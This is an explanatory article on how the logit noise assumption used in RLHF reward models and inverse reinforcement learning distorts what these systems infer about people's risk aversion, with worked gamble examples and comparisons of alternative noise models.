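# How the logit noise assumption affects what AI systems learn about people's risk attitudes

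## What does it take to read a person's risk attitude from inconsistent choices?

A person's risk attitude is how much average payoff they will give up to avoid uncertainty. Anyone who invests, insures or picks a treatment on another person's behalf needs some estimate of it, but nobody can observe it directly. Researchers infer it by offering someone a series of gambles and working back to preferences that would produce the person's choices. AI systems that learn what people want from their behaviour do much the same, usually with the logit rule, which AI researchers call the Boltzmann-rational model. This rule assumes that people's choices are partly random, with odds that depend on how much better one option is than the other.

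People offered the same pair of gambles twice quite often choose a different one the second time. A fixed, strict preference cannot produce both answers, so inferring someone's preference from their choices requires a model of the noise as well as a model of the preference. The two are hard to separate. A person who takes the safe option 75% of the time might be mildly cautious with fairly little noise in their choices, or very cautious with a lot of noise, and which of these a learner infers depends on its noise model.

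### How often people contradict themselves

In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) had 155 people choose between the gambles in the same 47 pairs four times, for real money and without feedback. Participants made the same choice on any two showings of a pair 80.7% of the time. In a second experiment, 28 people went through 72 pairs twelve times over three days, and the rate was 76.0%. Spicer and colleagues also cite rates of 79% from an experiment by Glöckner and Pachur and 89.8% from one by Hey, who compared only neighbouring rounds. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) put the usual range at 75–85%.

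Choosing at random would give 50% agreement, so these people's choices are far from random. If someone takes their favoured option with probability p each time, independently, their choices on two showings of a pair agree with probability p² + (1−p)², so 80.7% agreement corresponds to a p of about 0.89. This is a rough estimate because p differs between easy and hard pairs. The figures also leave out the few people who kept failing check questions in which one gamble was plainly better, so they describe participants who were paying attention.

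Changed circumstances explain little of this inconsistency. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, cites several experiments in which people changed their answer when a question was repeated only minutes later, with no change in their wealth or anything else that should matter. Spicer and colleagues found that the order of the questions had no effect, but that people grew more consistent with practice. In the first experiment, though, choices also drifted from the option with the higher average towards the option with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. So part of what looks like noise over a long session may be a slow change in how people choose.

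In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people the same fifteen menus of lotteries five times. About a fifth made choices compatible with one fixed set of expected-utility preferences throughout. About half of these consistent choosers made choices that revealed indifference between at least two different lotteries, and switching between lotteries a person is indifferent between is not a mistake.

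Some of the remaining inconsistency is apparently deliberate, with people spreading their choices as a hedge or to avoid regret. In an experiment described in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), Agranov and Ortoleva told participants that the same question would come up several times in a row, and 71% still gave differing answers. Adamo and Coricelli repeated the design in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice* and found that 65% of participants switched when the repeats were announced and consecutive, compared with 84% when they were spaced out. A learner can still fit a probability to such behaviour, but the gap between two utilities may not drive it.

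### Utility and the vocabulary of gambles

*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) opens with a useful running example. Gamble x pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1, while option y pays $5 for sure. Gamble x pays $6.90 on average, so a person who cares only about the average payoff chooses x, but a sufficiently cautious person chooses y.

Expected utility theory gives "sufficiently cautious" an exact meaning. Each sum of money m has a utility u(m), and the value U of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Here U(x) = 0.9·u(1) + 0.1·u(60) and U(y) = u(5), and the person prefers whichever option has the higher U. Caution comes from the curvature of u. If an extra dollar adds less utility the more money one already has, the $60 prize adds less to U(x) than its size suggests.

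Most applied work takes u from one of two families, each with a single risk-aversion coefficient ω. CRRA utility (constant relative risk aversion) is

u(m) = m^(1−ω) / (1−ω), with u(m) = log m at ω = 1.

At ω = 0 utility is simply money, and higher values bend the curve more. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves CRRA preferences alone: someone who takes $5 over x also takes $50 over a gamble on $10 and $600 with the same probabilities. CARA utility (constant absolute risk aversion) is

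u(m) = (1 − e^(−ωm)) / ω, with u(m) = m at ω = 0.

Under CARA, adding the same sum to every payoff changes nothing, so a person who takes $5 over x also takes $105 over a gamble on $101 and $160. The CRRA and CARA coefficients are on different scales. A CRRA chooser is indifferent between x and y when ω is about 0.19, and a CARA chooser when ω is about 0.02. This indifference level is the most useful single fact about a pair of gambles. People whose ω is below it prefer x, and people whose ω is above it prefer y. From here on, ω means the CRRA coefficient unless otherwise stated.

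For a person with ω = 0.5, the gamble has utility U(x) ≈ 3.35 and the sure $5 has utility U(y) ≈ 4.47, so they prefer the sure $5. Their certainty equivalent for x, the sure amount they value as much as the gamble, is about $2.80.

Two relations between gambles don't depend on any one person's ω. One gamble dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every sum of money and a better chance of reaching some sum. A copy of x with its top prize raised to $70 dominates x, and everyone who likes money should choose it over x. A mean-preserving spread makes a gamble riskier without changing its average. In Wilcox's example, an even chance of 50 or 150 is a mean-preserving spread of a sure 100. Every expected-utility maximiser whose utility curve flattens as money grows prefers the sure 100. Gamble x is riskier than y but is not a mean-preserving spread of it, because x has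 a higher average.

People's answers are also noisy when they are asked directly for their certainty equivalents. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) gathered several hundred experiments that posed the same comparison as both a choice and a valuation. For instance, someone who values an even chance of $30 at less than $14 should choose a sure $14 over it. In 70–80% of the experiments, people looked more cautious when choosing than when valuing, which earlier researchers had read as a sign that stable preferences do not exist or that one of the two methods is faulty. Once O'Donoghue and colleagues allowed for noise and for differences between people, 80–90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences. A more demanding test, on data that linked each person's choices to their own valuations, rejected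 stability in about 80% of 84 groupings, though choices were the more cautious measure in only about half of them. This test assumes that preferences and noise are both normally distributed, so the rejections might be due to that assumption being wrong. Whether researchers use choices or valuations, their conclusions about preferences depend on what they assume about noise.

### Three rules for noisy choice

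The logit rule puts the noise on top of utility. Suppose that at the moment of choice each option's expected utility receives an independent random shock, and the person takes the option with the higher total. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the chance of choosing x works out as

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[U(x) − U(y)])).

The precision parameter λ is the inverse of the size of the shocks. The choice becomes a coin toss as λ approaches zero, and the person nearly always takes the option they prefer when λ is large. This model belongs to a wider class that economists call strong utility, in which choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility between the options. Wilcox identifies the defining feature of this class as a single λ for every pair of gambles, whatever the sums involved.

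In a random-preference model the noise sits inside the preference. The person's coefficient wobbles from one choice to the next, and each time they choose without error according to the value it happens to have. The chance of choosing x is then the chance that the coefficient lands on the side of the indifference level that favours x. With logistic noise around a central value ω, and with ω* for the indifference level of the pair,

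P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[ω* − ω])).

This form applies to pairs like the standing example, where low coefficients favour x and high ones favour y.

Wilcox proposed contextual utility, which keeps the logit formula but measures the utility difference against the range of outcomes on offer:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[U(x) − U(y)] / [u(best) − u(worst)])).

Here "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest payoffs across both gambles, $60 and $1 in the example. The idea comes from perception experiments in the 1950s, in which listeners confused a given pair of tones more often when the whole set of tones they heard covered a wider range. Wilcox supposes that people judge gambles similarly, with errors that grow in proportion to the range of utilities across the two gambles.

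For a person with ω = 0.5, and with λ = 1 in every rule, the standing example gives these results:

| Rule | Where the noise enters | What λ multiplies | Chance of choosing x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Utility of each option | A difference in utility | 25% |
| Random preference | Risk-aversion coefficient | A difference in ω | 42% |
| Contextual utility | Utility, in proportion to the range | A fraction of the utility range | 48% |

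The rows don't show which model describes the most precise chooser, because λ = 1 multiplies a different quantity in each. In the logit rule it multiplies the utility gap between x and y, which is 1.12. In the random-preference model it multiplies the gap between the person's coefficient and the indifference level, which is about 0.31, and in contextual utility it multiplies the utility gap as a fraction of the range, which is only 0.08. The same λ therefore moves the logit probability further from 50%. To match the logit rule's 25% on this one choice, the random-preference model needs a λ of about 3.6 and contextual utility needs one of about 13.5.

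With λ set that way, the three rules are indistinguishable on this pair for this person. Their predictions differ when a learner applies the same λ to a different pair or to a person with a different ω, which it must do whenever it pools choices.

### From choices back to a risk attitude

A learner runs these formulas in reverse. Under maximum likelihood it tries out values of ω and λ, computes for each the probability of the choices the person actually made, and keeps the values that make those choices most probable. With independent choices the probabilities multiply, so in practice one adds up logarithms. For the logit rule the quantity to maximise is

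log L = −Σ log(1 + exp(−z·λ[U(x) − U(y)])),

where the sum runs over all the pairs and z is +1 if the person took x and −1 if they took y. Chen and Liu write out the same expression with 1/σ in place of λ.

Suppose someone sees the standing pair 100 times and chooses x 25 times. Any particular sequence with those totals has probability P²⁵(1−P)⁷⁵, where P is the probability of choosing x under the model. This is highest at P = 0.25, so the learner looks for a coefficient that gives 25%. With λ fixed at 1, the logit rule gives 25% at ω ≈ 0.48 and again near 1.20, since the rule is not monotone. The random-preference model gives it at about 1.3. Contextual utility cannot give 25% at λ = 1, because even an infinitely risk-averse person would choose x about 29% of the time. The same choices can therefore indicate moderate caution under the logit rule but more risk aversion than any coefficient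 can represent under contextual utility.

That comparison is a little unfair, since λ = 1 means a different amount of noise each time. Estimating λ too would fix this, but it takes more than one pair. Under the logit rule, ω = 0.3 with λ = 1.8 also gives 25%, as do many other combinations, so the learner needs several pairs with different indifference levels. It might keep x fixed and vary the sure amount. Our person with ω = 0.5 would split evenly at about $2.80, which would identify ω, and how quickly the split changes above and below that amount would identify λ.

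All three rules give a probability of exactly 50% at the point of indifference, so a learner with many choices near that point will estimate much the same ω whichever rule it uses. Farther from indifference, the rules differ in how quickly the probability moves away from 50%, and a learner that has to use whatever choices it observes can't control how close they are to indifference.

Bayesian learners use the same probabilities but start from a prior, a set of weights on the possible values of ω, and multiply each weight by the probability of the observed choice under that value. Suppose a learner puts half its weight on ω = 0 and half on ω = 0.5, then sees the person take the sure $5 once. Under the logit rule with λ = 1, a person makes this choice 13% of the time if ω = 0 and 75% of the time if ω = 0.5, so the weight on 0.5 rises from 50% to 85%. Under the random-preference model with λ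 = 1, it rises only to 56%. The noise model thus determines both how much a single choice counts as evidence and where the estimate ends up.

The method does not require u to have a CRRA or CARA form. Chen and Liu let u be any rising curve that bends downwards, subject to a limit on its steepness, and fit it together with the noise by maximum likelihood. They tested this on a simulated person whose choices followed the logit rule. The largest error among the estimates fell from 0.55 after 100 questions to 0.24 after 1,000, or to 0.15 when the pairs were varied enough to give information about every part of the curve. These results are for the favourable case in which the noise model is correct. Chen and Liu remark that the estimates "may lose efficiency" if the noise model is wrong. This understates the problem, because more data can then bring a learner closer to the wrong value.

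### The arbitrary scale of utility

Expected-utility theory fixes u only up to its zero point and its unit, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by ten, or adding a hundred to each, leaves every preference between gambles unchanged. But the logit rule turns the size of U(x) − U(y) into a probability. An added constant cancels in that difference, while multiplying by a constant rescales it, so the probability depends partly on the unit somebody chose for the utility function.

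The standing example shows how much the scale of utility can affect the predicted choice probabilities, even when the person, the gambles and the preference stay the same. Some researchers leave out the division by 1−ω and write CRRA utility as m^(1−ω). For ω = 0.5, that halves all the utilities and raises the logit chance of choosing x at λ = 1 from 25% to 36%. If we instead keep the original formula but enter the payoffs in cents, utilities at ω = 0.5 rise tenfold and the chance of choosing x falls to roughly 1 in 75,000.

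Adjusting λ can undo any such change for one person with a known ω. But the right adjustment depends on ω, which the learner is trying to estimate. Going from dollars to cents multiplies utility differences by 100 when ω = 0, by 10 when ω = 0.5, and by 1 when ω = 1, so λ has to be divided by a different number in each case. Wilcox makes the same point about leaving out the division by 1−ω, which is algebraically equivalent to giving each person a precision parameter tied to their own |1−ω|. So a learner that holds λ constant while it compares candidate values of ω, or that shares one λ among many people, assumes something about how noise varies with risk aversion, perhaps unintentionally.

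Chen and Liu acknowledge that choices alone cannot separate the scale of utility from the scale of the noise, so they fix the scale of utility by setting the utility of receiving nothing to 0 and the utility of the largest relevant payoff to 1. This makes λ interpretable, but only relative to the payoff the analyst treated as the largest.

The other two rules avoid this problem. A random-preference model uses only the ranking of the options at each value of ω, and rankings have no units. In contextual utility, the arbitrary constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the 48% in the table stays the same in dollars, in cents, or with the plain power formula. But each rule requires its own substantive assumption. If everyone has the same logistic noise, the random-preference model treats a shift in ω from 0.5 to 0.7 for one person as exactly as likely as a shift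 from 2.5 to 2.7 for someone whose central value is two points higher. Contextual utility requires errors to grow in step with the range between the best and worst payoffs, which may not be true of human judgement.

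## How do AI systems that learn from people model risky choices?

Most AI systems that learn from people use the logit rule, but few have a parameter for risk attitude. Most learn a score, called a reward, for each thing a person might choose, and assume that the person wants as much reward as possible on average. A smaller group of systems estimates people's risk attitudes. Only some of these combine logit noise with expected utility, so the problems with that combination don't affect them all equally.

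### Reward models and inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known use of the logit rule is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make language models more helpful. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns from these comparisons to give each response a score r, and further training pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how often people pick the response they value more. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

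P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[r(A) − r(B)])).

This is the logit rule with reward in place of expected utility. If people prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, the best-fitting scores differ by about 1.1 at λ = 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that practitioners usually treat λ as a constant, and its own baseline sets λ to 1. Fixing λ is fairly harmless for a reward model because its scores can take any value, so halving λ just doubles the gaps between them. A learner that restricts utility to a family such as CRRA, in fixed units, can't rescale utility to compensate for a change in λ.

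Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour, instead of comparisons, to find a reward function that would make their actions sensible. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists the main versions. The earliest, from 2000, assumed that people act optimally. Later ones allow for mistakes, typically by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(λQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it.

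In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this Boltzmann-rational model the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and alignment. They write it with expected utility in the exponent, which gives exactly the logit rule for gambles. Researchers have also applied the model to reward functions that people write down, to whole strategies and to things people say.

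### What a risk-neutral learner does with cautious choices

According to Lazzati and Metelli, the standard models of inverse reinforcement learning all treat people as risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average of their total reward. If reward is money, such a learner can't explain caution. Gamble x from the previous section (a 10% chance of $60, otherwise $1) pays $1.90 more on average than the sure $5, so under the logit rule the chance of choosing it is at least 50% for every λ. If someone takes the gamble only 25% of the time, the fitted λ is zero, and the learner treats a consistently cautious person as one who chooses at random.

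A learner that estimates a reward for each outcome does better, because it can fit the same choices by making the reward for $60 much less than twelve times the reward for $5. For one-off choices, such a reward function is a utility function, so calling the learner risk neutral is a little misleading.

When rewards add up over time, people's willingness to take a risk can depend on how much they have already earned. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of someone choosing between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. Many people would take the gamble if they had already earned €1,000, but the €50 if they had earned nothing. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't represent this, because it gives the gamble the same value however the person arrived at the choice. One could add past earnings to the description of each situation, but the number of situations might then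 grow exponentially with the length of the task.

Combining risk attitude and reward in one estimate also makes the estimate harder to reuse. A learned reward might be low because the person doesn't want the outcome much or because they dislike the uncertainty around it, and these two reasons lead to different predictions in a new setting. RLHF has a similar limitation. If people prefer the more cautious of two pieces of medical advice, its score goes up, but we can't tell from the score alone whether they expected a better average result or wanted a narrower range of results.

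### Learners that put the noise on a risk-adjusted value

Some researchers have kept logit noise but replaced expected utility. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, assume that people judge uncertain costs by a coherent risk measure. This is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number and meets four conditions:

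- A cost that is at least as high in every case never gets a lower number.
- Adding a fixed sum to the cost in every case adds that sum to the number.
- Multiplying all costs by a positive factor multiplies the number by it.
- Two costs taken together never get a higher number than the sum of their separate numbers.

Any such rule is equivalent to calculating the average cost under each probability distribution in a set and using the highest. The set, which Singh and colleagues call the risk envelope, represents the person's attitude to risk. If it contains only the true distribution, the person is risk neutral, and if it contains every distribution, they plan for the worst possible outcome. Someone whose envelope puts the chance of gamble x's $60 prize anywhere between 5% and 15% uses 5%, so they value the gamble at $3.95 and prefer the sure $5. Their caution comes from pessimism about the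 odds, whereas in expected utility it comes from the curvature of the utility function.

The method for a single decision assumes that the person acted optimally, with no noise, so each observed action rules out some possible envelopes. For a series of decisions, Singh and colleagues make the probability of a plan proportional to exp(−λ × risk-adjusted cost). They then use maximum likelihood to fit the envelope and the weights the person puts on things like following distance and smooth acceleration, but they do not fit λ. The weights have to sum to one, so the learner can't rescale them to make up for a badly chosen λ.

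A test of this version used ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant followed a car as closely as they could without hitting it, while that car randomly chose one of four manoeuvres every 1.5 seconds. The model was fitted to one minute of driving and tested on another. Its error in predicting following distance was between 2.6% and 22.0% lower than a risk-neutral model's, and about 11% lower on average across the ten drivers. The improvement was largest for cautious drivers. One of them drove as if the chance of the lead car braking was between 50% and 85%, when it was 30%.

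The risk-neutral model in this comparison also used logit noise, so the experiment does not test the form of the noise. It does provide evidence, from a small sample, that including a risk attitude helps to predict how people drive. A robot car could use such a model to predict what nearby drivers will do, and it would need a sensible λ to give each prediction the right weight.

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) adjusts for risk differently, drawing on prospect theory, a descriptive theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The value of an uncertain reward Y is the number z at which the average of v(Y − z) equals a set level, where v is a function that can treat gains and losses differently. One of the simplest choices of v it discusses shrinks gains by some fraction and enlarges losses by the same fraction.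 With a fraction of one half and a set level of zero, gamble x is worth about $3.11, which, like a certainty equivalent, is an amount of reward and not a utility.

Ratliff and Mazumdar also assume logit noise, applied to the long-run version of z, and they estimate the parameters of v by gradient descent. Their method could estimate λ too, but they fix it at 4 in both of their examples, a small grid world and a model of ride-sharing passengers facing changing prices.

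These two approaches share some, but not all, of the problems of applying logit noise to expected utility. When the choice is between a gamble and a sure amount, greater caution lowers the value of the gamble but doesn't change the value of the sure amount. So at a fixed λ, the chance of gambling always falls as caution rises, whereas with CRRA utility it can fall and then rise.

### Learners that use expected utility

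Lazzati and Metelli assume that the person maximises the expected utility of their total reward without error, so their model has no λ. The learner knows the reward function and estimates only the utility function, which can be any continuous, strictly increasing curve between two fixed endpoints. The model can represent the person with €1,000 in their pocket because utility depends on everything they have earned so far.

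Without noise, choices give only upper and lower limits on a risk attitude. If a CRRA chooser takes the sure $5 over x, the learner can conclude that ω is above 0.19, and seeing the same choice again adds no information. Lazzati and Metelli prove that one person's behaviour in one environment is generally compatible with many utility functions, some of which make wrong predictions when the environment changes. Observing the person in several environments narrows the set of compatible functions.

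Inconsistent choices are a more basic difficulty for a model that assumes exact maximisation. If someone chooses x over another option 25 times out of 100, the model implies that they are indifferent between the two. The same would follow if they had chosen x 75 times, so the model can't use the frequency of a choice as evidence of how strongly someone prefers it.

Chen and Liu do put logit noise on expected utility. Their method, introduced in the previous section, fits λ together with a free-form utility curve. They then use the fitted curve to choose an investment portfolio, which makes theirs the closest of these methods to an automated financial adviser. They prove that the choice of portfolio is robust, in a probabilistic sense, to errors in the person's answers and in the estimated curve. The proof assumes that the person follows the logit rule.

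| Learner | What is noisy | What it estimates | λ | Logit noise on expected utility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, single decision | Nothing | Risk envelope, and cost weights if unknown | None | No |
| Singh and colleagues, series of decisions | Risk-adjusted cost | Risk envelope and cost weights | Not fitted | No |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Risk-adjusted long-run reward | Response to gains and losses | Fixed at 4 in the examples | No |
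| Lazzati and Metelli | Nothing | Utility of total reward | None | No |
| Chen and Liu | Expected utility | Utility of money | Fitted | Yes |

### Letting λ vary between comparisons

Recent work on RLHF has questioned whether a single λ can describe all of a person's judgements. Earlier proposals varied it by type of feedback, by the annotator's expertise or by the difficulty of the question. Horter and colleagues vary it for each individual comparison, according to how likely the preferred response is to reflect a cognitive bias. A language model acting as judge estimates this probability, D, and the learner then sets

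λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspected bias at which λ drops to one half and k controls how sharply it drops. A comparison that looks sound gets a λ near 1, and one that looks biased gets a λ near 0 and has little influence on the reward model.

They tested this on questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, where people rely too heavily on the first piece of information they see. They simulated the annotators, and for each question the biased answer won three comparisons out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a language model trained with the varying λ answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. A model trained with a fixed λ answered correctly about 1.7% of the time, whether λ was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

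This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If λ is the same for every comparison, the reward model reproduces the three-to-one majority for the biased answer, and changing λ only rescales the scores. The right answer can get the higher score only if the comparison it won has more than three times the λ of each comparison it lost. The method therefore depends on the judge being able to distinguish the comparison it won from those it lost. Horter and colleagues found gains of more than 80 percentage points for all 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but of at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%.

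This experiment did not involve gambles. Under contextual utility, the learner can calculate the change in precision from the options themselves, but λ here depends on someone's view of which judgements are mistaken. For risky choices, that view is contentious. If a judge counted turning down a favourable gamble as a bias, the learner would give less weight to cautious choices and infer that the person is more willing to take risks. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, and argue that they reinterpret preferences only where psychologists have long found people to be less rational.

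### Training a language model towards a chosen risk attitude

The logit rule also describes how language models choose. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, then picks one with probability proportional to exp(logit / temperature), where temperature is a setting that controls randomness. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. With single-letter answers, the logit rule holds exactly, and the logits are the utilities.

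They described each portfolio by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, in percent, and assumed that its utility is

V = μ − b(σ² + μ²),

where a higher b means more aversion to risk. The term in brackets is the average squared return, so V is the expected utility of someone with a quadratic utility function. This is therefore another case of logit noise on expected utility, and Buchanan and Foster estimated both b and the multiplier on V, which plays the part of λ. All twelve models were risk averse, with b between about 0.003 and 0.011.

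Buchanan and Foster then trained one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, to have a risk attitude they chose. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the gap between the two logits that the chosen b implies, and adjusted the model's weights to bring its actual gap closer to that value. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 40%, and the other 6% and 10%. At λ = 1, a model with b = 0.0001 should choose the riskier one 86% of the time, and a model with b = 0.0045 less than 1% of the time.

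Buchanan and Foster aimed for those two values. On new pairs of portfolios, the trained models had estimated values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, 13% below and 1% above the targets. These differences are small in practice but larger than the reported standard errors can explain. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning beforehand, so the experiment doesn't establish that the attitude would persist in a model that reasons at length before choosing.

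The researchers picked the target numbers in this experiment. To train a system to act for a particular client, a developer would first need to estimate the client's risk attitude. The training would fit the system to a biased estimate as closely as to a correct one.

### Why researchers keep the logit rule

Convenience is a large part of why these systems use the logit formula. It is short, it covers any number of options, and a single parameter sets where choices fall between random and perfectly maximising. It also gives smooth gradients, which training a neural network requires. The formula is harder to use when people choose whole sequences of actions, because the learner has to add up exp(λQ) over every sequence they could have chosen. Singh and colleagues avoided this by reducing each driver's options to 15 possible movements for the current stage and 5 for the next.

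There are also theoretical arguments for the rule, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues review. The best known is based on maximum entropy. Suppose we know only the average utility a person obtains from their choices. Among all the choice probabilities consistent with that average, we might pick those with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, because doing so adds the fewest further assumptions. Maximizing entropy in this way gives log pᵢ = λUᵢ + a constant, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(λUᵢ). The precision parameter λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint that fixes average utility.

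This argument is weaker than it looks for pairs of gambles, because with only two options the average utility already determines both probabilities, and maximising entropy adds nothing. The argument yields a single λ for many pairs if the constraint applies to utility summed over all of them. But that assumes that a given difference in utility affects the person's accuracy equally in every pair, which critics of the logit rule dispute.

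The logit rule can also follow from the mental effort of choosing. If a person begins with no inclination towards any option, and moving away from even odds takes effort, then the best trade-off between effort and expected utility produces the logit rule when effort is measured in one specific way, based on relative entropy. A single λ again requires the exchange rate between effort and utility to be the same for every choice.

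The rule also follows from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Buchanan and Foster found that this axiom fails even for language models whose answers follow the logit formula by construction. When they added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, the odds between the original two shifted in all twelve models, because the logits changed with the available options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that people depart from their best choice in systematic ways that random noise can't represent.

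The strongest practical argument for the logit assumption is that it can make estimation a convex problem, meaning that any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall. Chen and Liu show how this works for gambles. A gamble's expected utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of its payoffs, so if the unknowns are those utilities multiplied by λ, the quantity inside the logistic function is linear in them. Each choice then adds a convex term to the quantity that the learner minimises. The limits on the utility curve's shape are linear constraints, so a computer can solve the whole problem reliably.

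The argument doesn't extend to logit noise with CRRA utility, where ω enters the payoffs' utilities as an exponent. Two values of ω can fit the same choices equally well, as with gamble x in the previous section. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by using a utility that is linear in b, so the difference in utility between two portfolios always moves in the same direction as b rises. They chose this form partly because Apesteguia and Ballester had shown that more common utility functions can make a risk attitude impossible to identify under logit noise.

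## What does a logit learner infer when one option is better in every respect?

Under the logit rule, the chance of a mistake depends on the size of the utility gap between two options, regardless of how easy the gap is to notice. To a risk-neutral person (ω = 0), gamble x (a 10% chance of $60, otherwise $1) is worth $6.90 on average, which is $1 more than a sure $5.90. A sure $11 is also worth $1 more than a sure $10. Only the first comparison takes arithmetic, but at λ = 1 the logit rule predicts that the person will choose the worse option 27% of the time in both.

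When offered $10 or $11, people almost never take the $10, which is an obviously dominated option. If λ is fixed, a learner that predicts frequent mistakes can account for their absence only by adjusting ω.

### Ten correct choices between $11 and $10

With CRRA utility, the utility gap between the two amounts shrinks as risk aversion rises, from 1 at ω = 0 to about 0.31 at ω = 0.5 and about 0.10 at ω = 1. At λ = 1, the predicted rate of choosing the $10 is therefore 27%, 42% and 48%, respectively.

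Suppose a learner gives equal weight to ω = 0 and ω = 0.5, then watches someone take the $11 ten times out of ten. The probability of this is 0.731¹⁰ if ω = 0 and 0.577¹⁰ if ω = 0.5, a ratio of about 11 to 1. The learner becomes 91% confident that the person is risk neutral. But neither option involved risk, and a person with any attitude to risk would have made the same ten choices.

Maximum likelihood does worse because no finite value of ω fits best. At ω = −1, which describes someone who seeks risk, the gap is 10.5 and the predicted error rate is about 1 in 36,000. Lower values of ω fit even better.

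Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, suggest that the general cause is that differences in expected utility vary greatly in size with the risk-aversion coefficient, so any one noise level suits only a limited range of risk attitudes. At λ = 1, only people with a low ω have utility gaps large enough for them to choose the better option reliably, so the learner wrongly treats reliable choices as evidence of a taste for risk.

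Even the direction of this error depends on the unit of money. If we enter the payoffs in hundreds of dollars, as 0.11 and 0.10, the gap grows with ω instead of shrinking. The same ten choices then favour ω = 0.5, though only by 1.1 to 1.

Dominated gambles have a similar effect to dominated sums of money. When the choice is between x and the copy with a $70 top prize, the logit rule with λ = 1 predicts that people will choose the inferior original 27% of the time at ω = 0 and 47% of the time at ω = 0.5, so each correct choice again counts as evidence of lower risk aversion.

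### What the other rules predict

A random-preference learner infers nothing about ω from these choices. The person prefers $11 to $10 whatever their coefficient at the moment of choice, so the model gives the correct choice a probability of 1 at every ω. Each of the ten choices therefore multiplies the likelihood by 1, which leaves it unchanged. The same holds for the two versions of gamble x.

Contextual utility also gives the right answer for two sure amounts, but for a different reason. The best outcome on offer is $11 and the worst is $10, so the utility gap equals the utility range, and their ratio is 1 for everyone. The predicted error rate is 1 / (1 + exp(λ)), which is 27% at λ = 1 and doesn't depend on ω. The rule therefore predicts the same error rate for $10.01 against $10 as for $1,000 against $10, which is slightly odd.

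This neutrality disappears when the dominated option is a gamble. In the choice between the $70 and $60 versions of x, the gap between the options is a small part of the range from $1 to $70. With λ at 13.5, the value that matched the logit rule's 25% on the standing example, contextual utility predicts that people choose the inferior version 45% of the time at ω = 0 and 47% at ω = 0.5. Those rates are implausibly high, and they vary with ω. Wilcox states the contextual formula only for pairs in which neither option dominates the other, so a learner that applies it to every pair goes beyond what he proposed.

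A learner can instead keep logit noise but apply it to certainty equivalents, a type of model that Keffert and Schweizer also discuss. A sure sum is its own certainty equivalent, so the gap between $11 and $10 is $1 at every ω, and these choices can't shift the estimate. The error rate at λ = 1 is still 27%.

### What changes when the learner fits λ

A learner that estimates λ can better explain ten correct choices by concluding that the person makes few mistakes. If it saw only choices of $11 over $10, it would raise λ without limit and learn nothing about ω. Problems arise when it pools these choices with real trade-offs, where people are much less consistent, because the obvious choices raise the estimate of λ while the trade-offs lower it.

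A hypothetical person spots every dominated option but otherwise follows the logit rule with ω = 0.5 and λ close to 1. They take x in ten of twenty choices against a sure $2.80 and in five of twenty against a sure $5. When choosing between $11 and $10, they always take the $11. The table gives a plain logit learner's maximum-likelihood estimates and the fitted model's predictions.

| Choices of $11 over $10 in the data | Fitted ω | Fitted λ | Predicted: x over $2.80 | Predicted: x over $5 | Predicted: $10 over $11 |
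|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.98 | 50% | 25% | 42% |
| 20 | 0.41 | 1.75 | 63% | 16% | 34% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 4.1 | 82% | 2% | 17% |
| Actual behaviour | 0.50 | About 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Without the obvious choices, the learner recovers the person's risk attitude and describes their trade-offs correctly. Adding twenty obvious choices lowers ω to 0.41, and the resulting compromise describes neither kind of choice correctly. Both predictions about gambles are now wrong, and the model still predicts that the person will take the $10 a third of the time. With a hundred obvious choices, it predicts that they will take x over $2.80 on 82% of occasions, when they actually do so on half.

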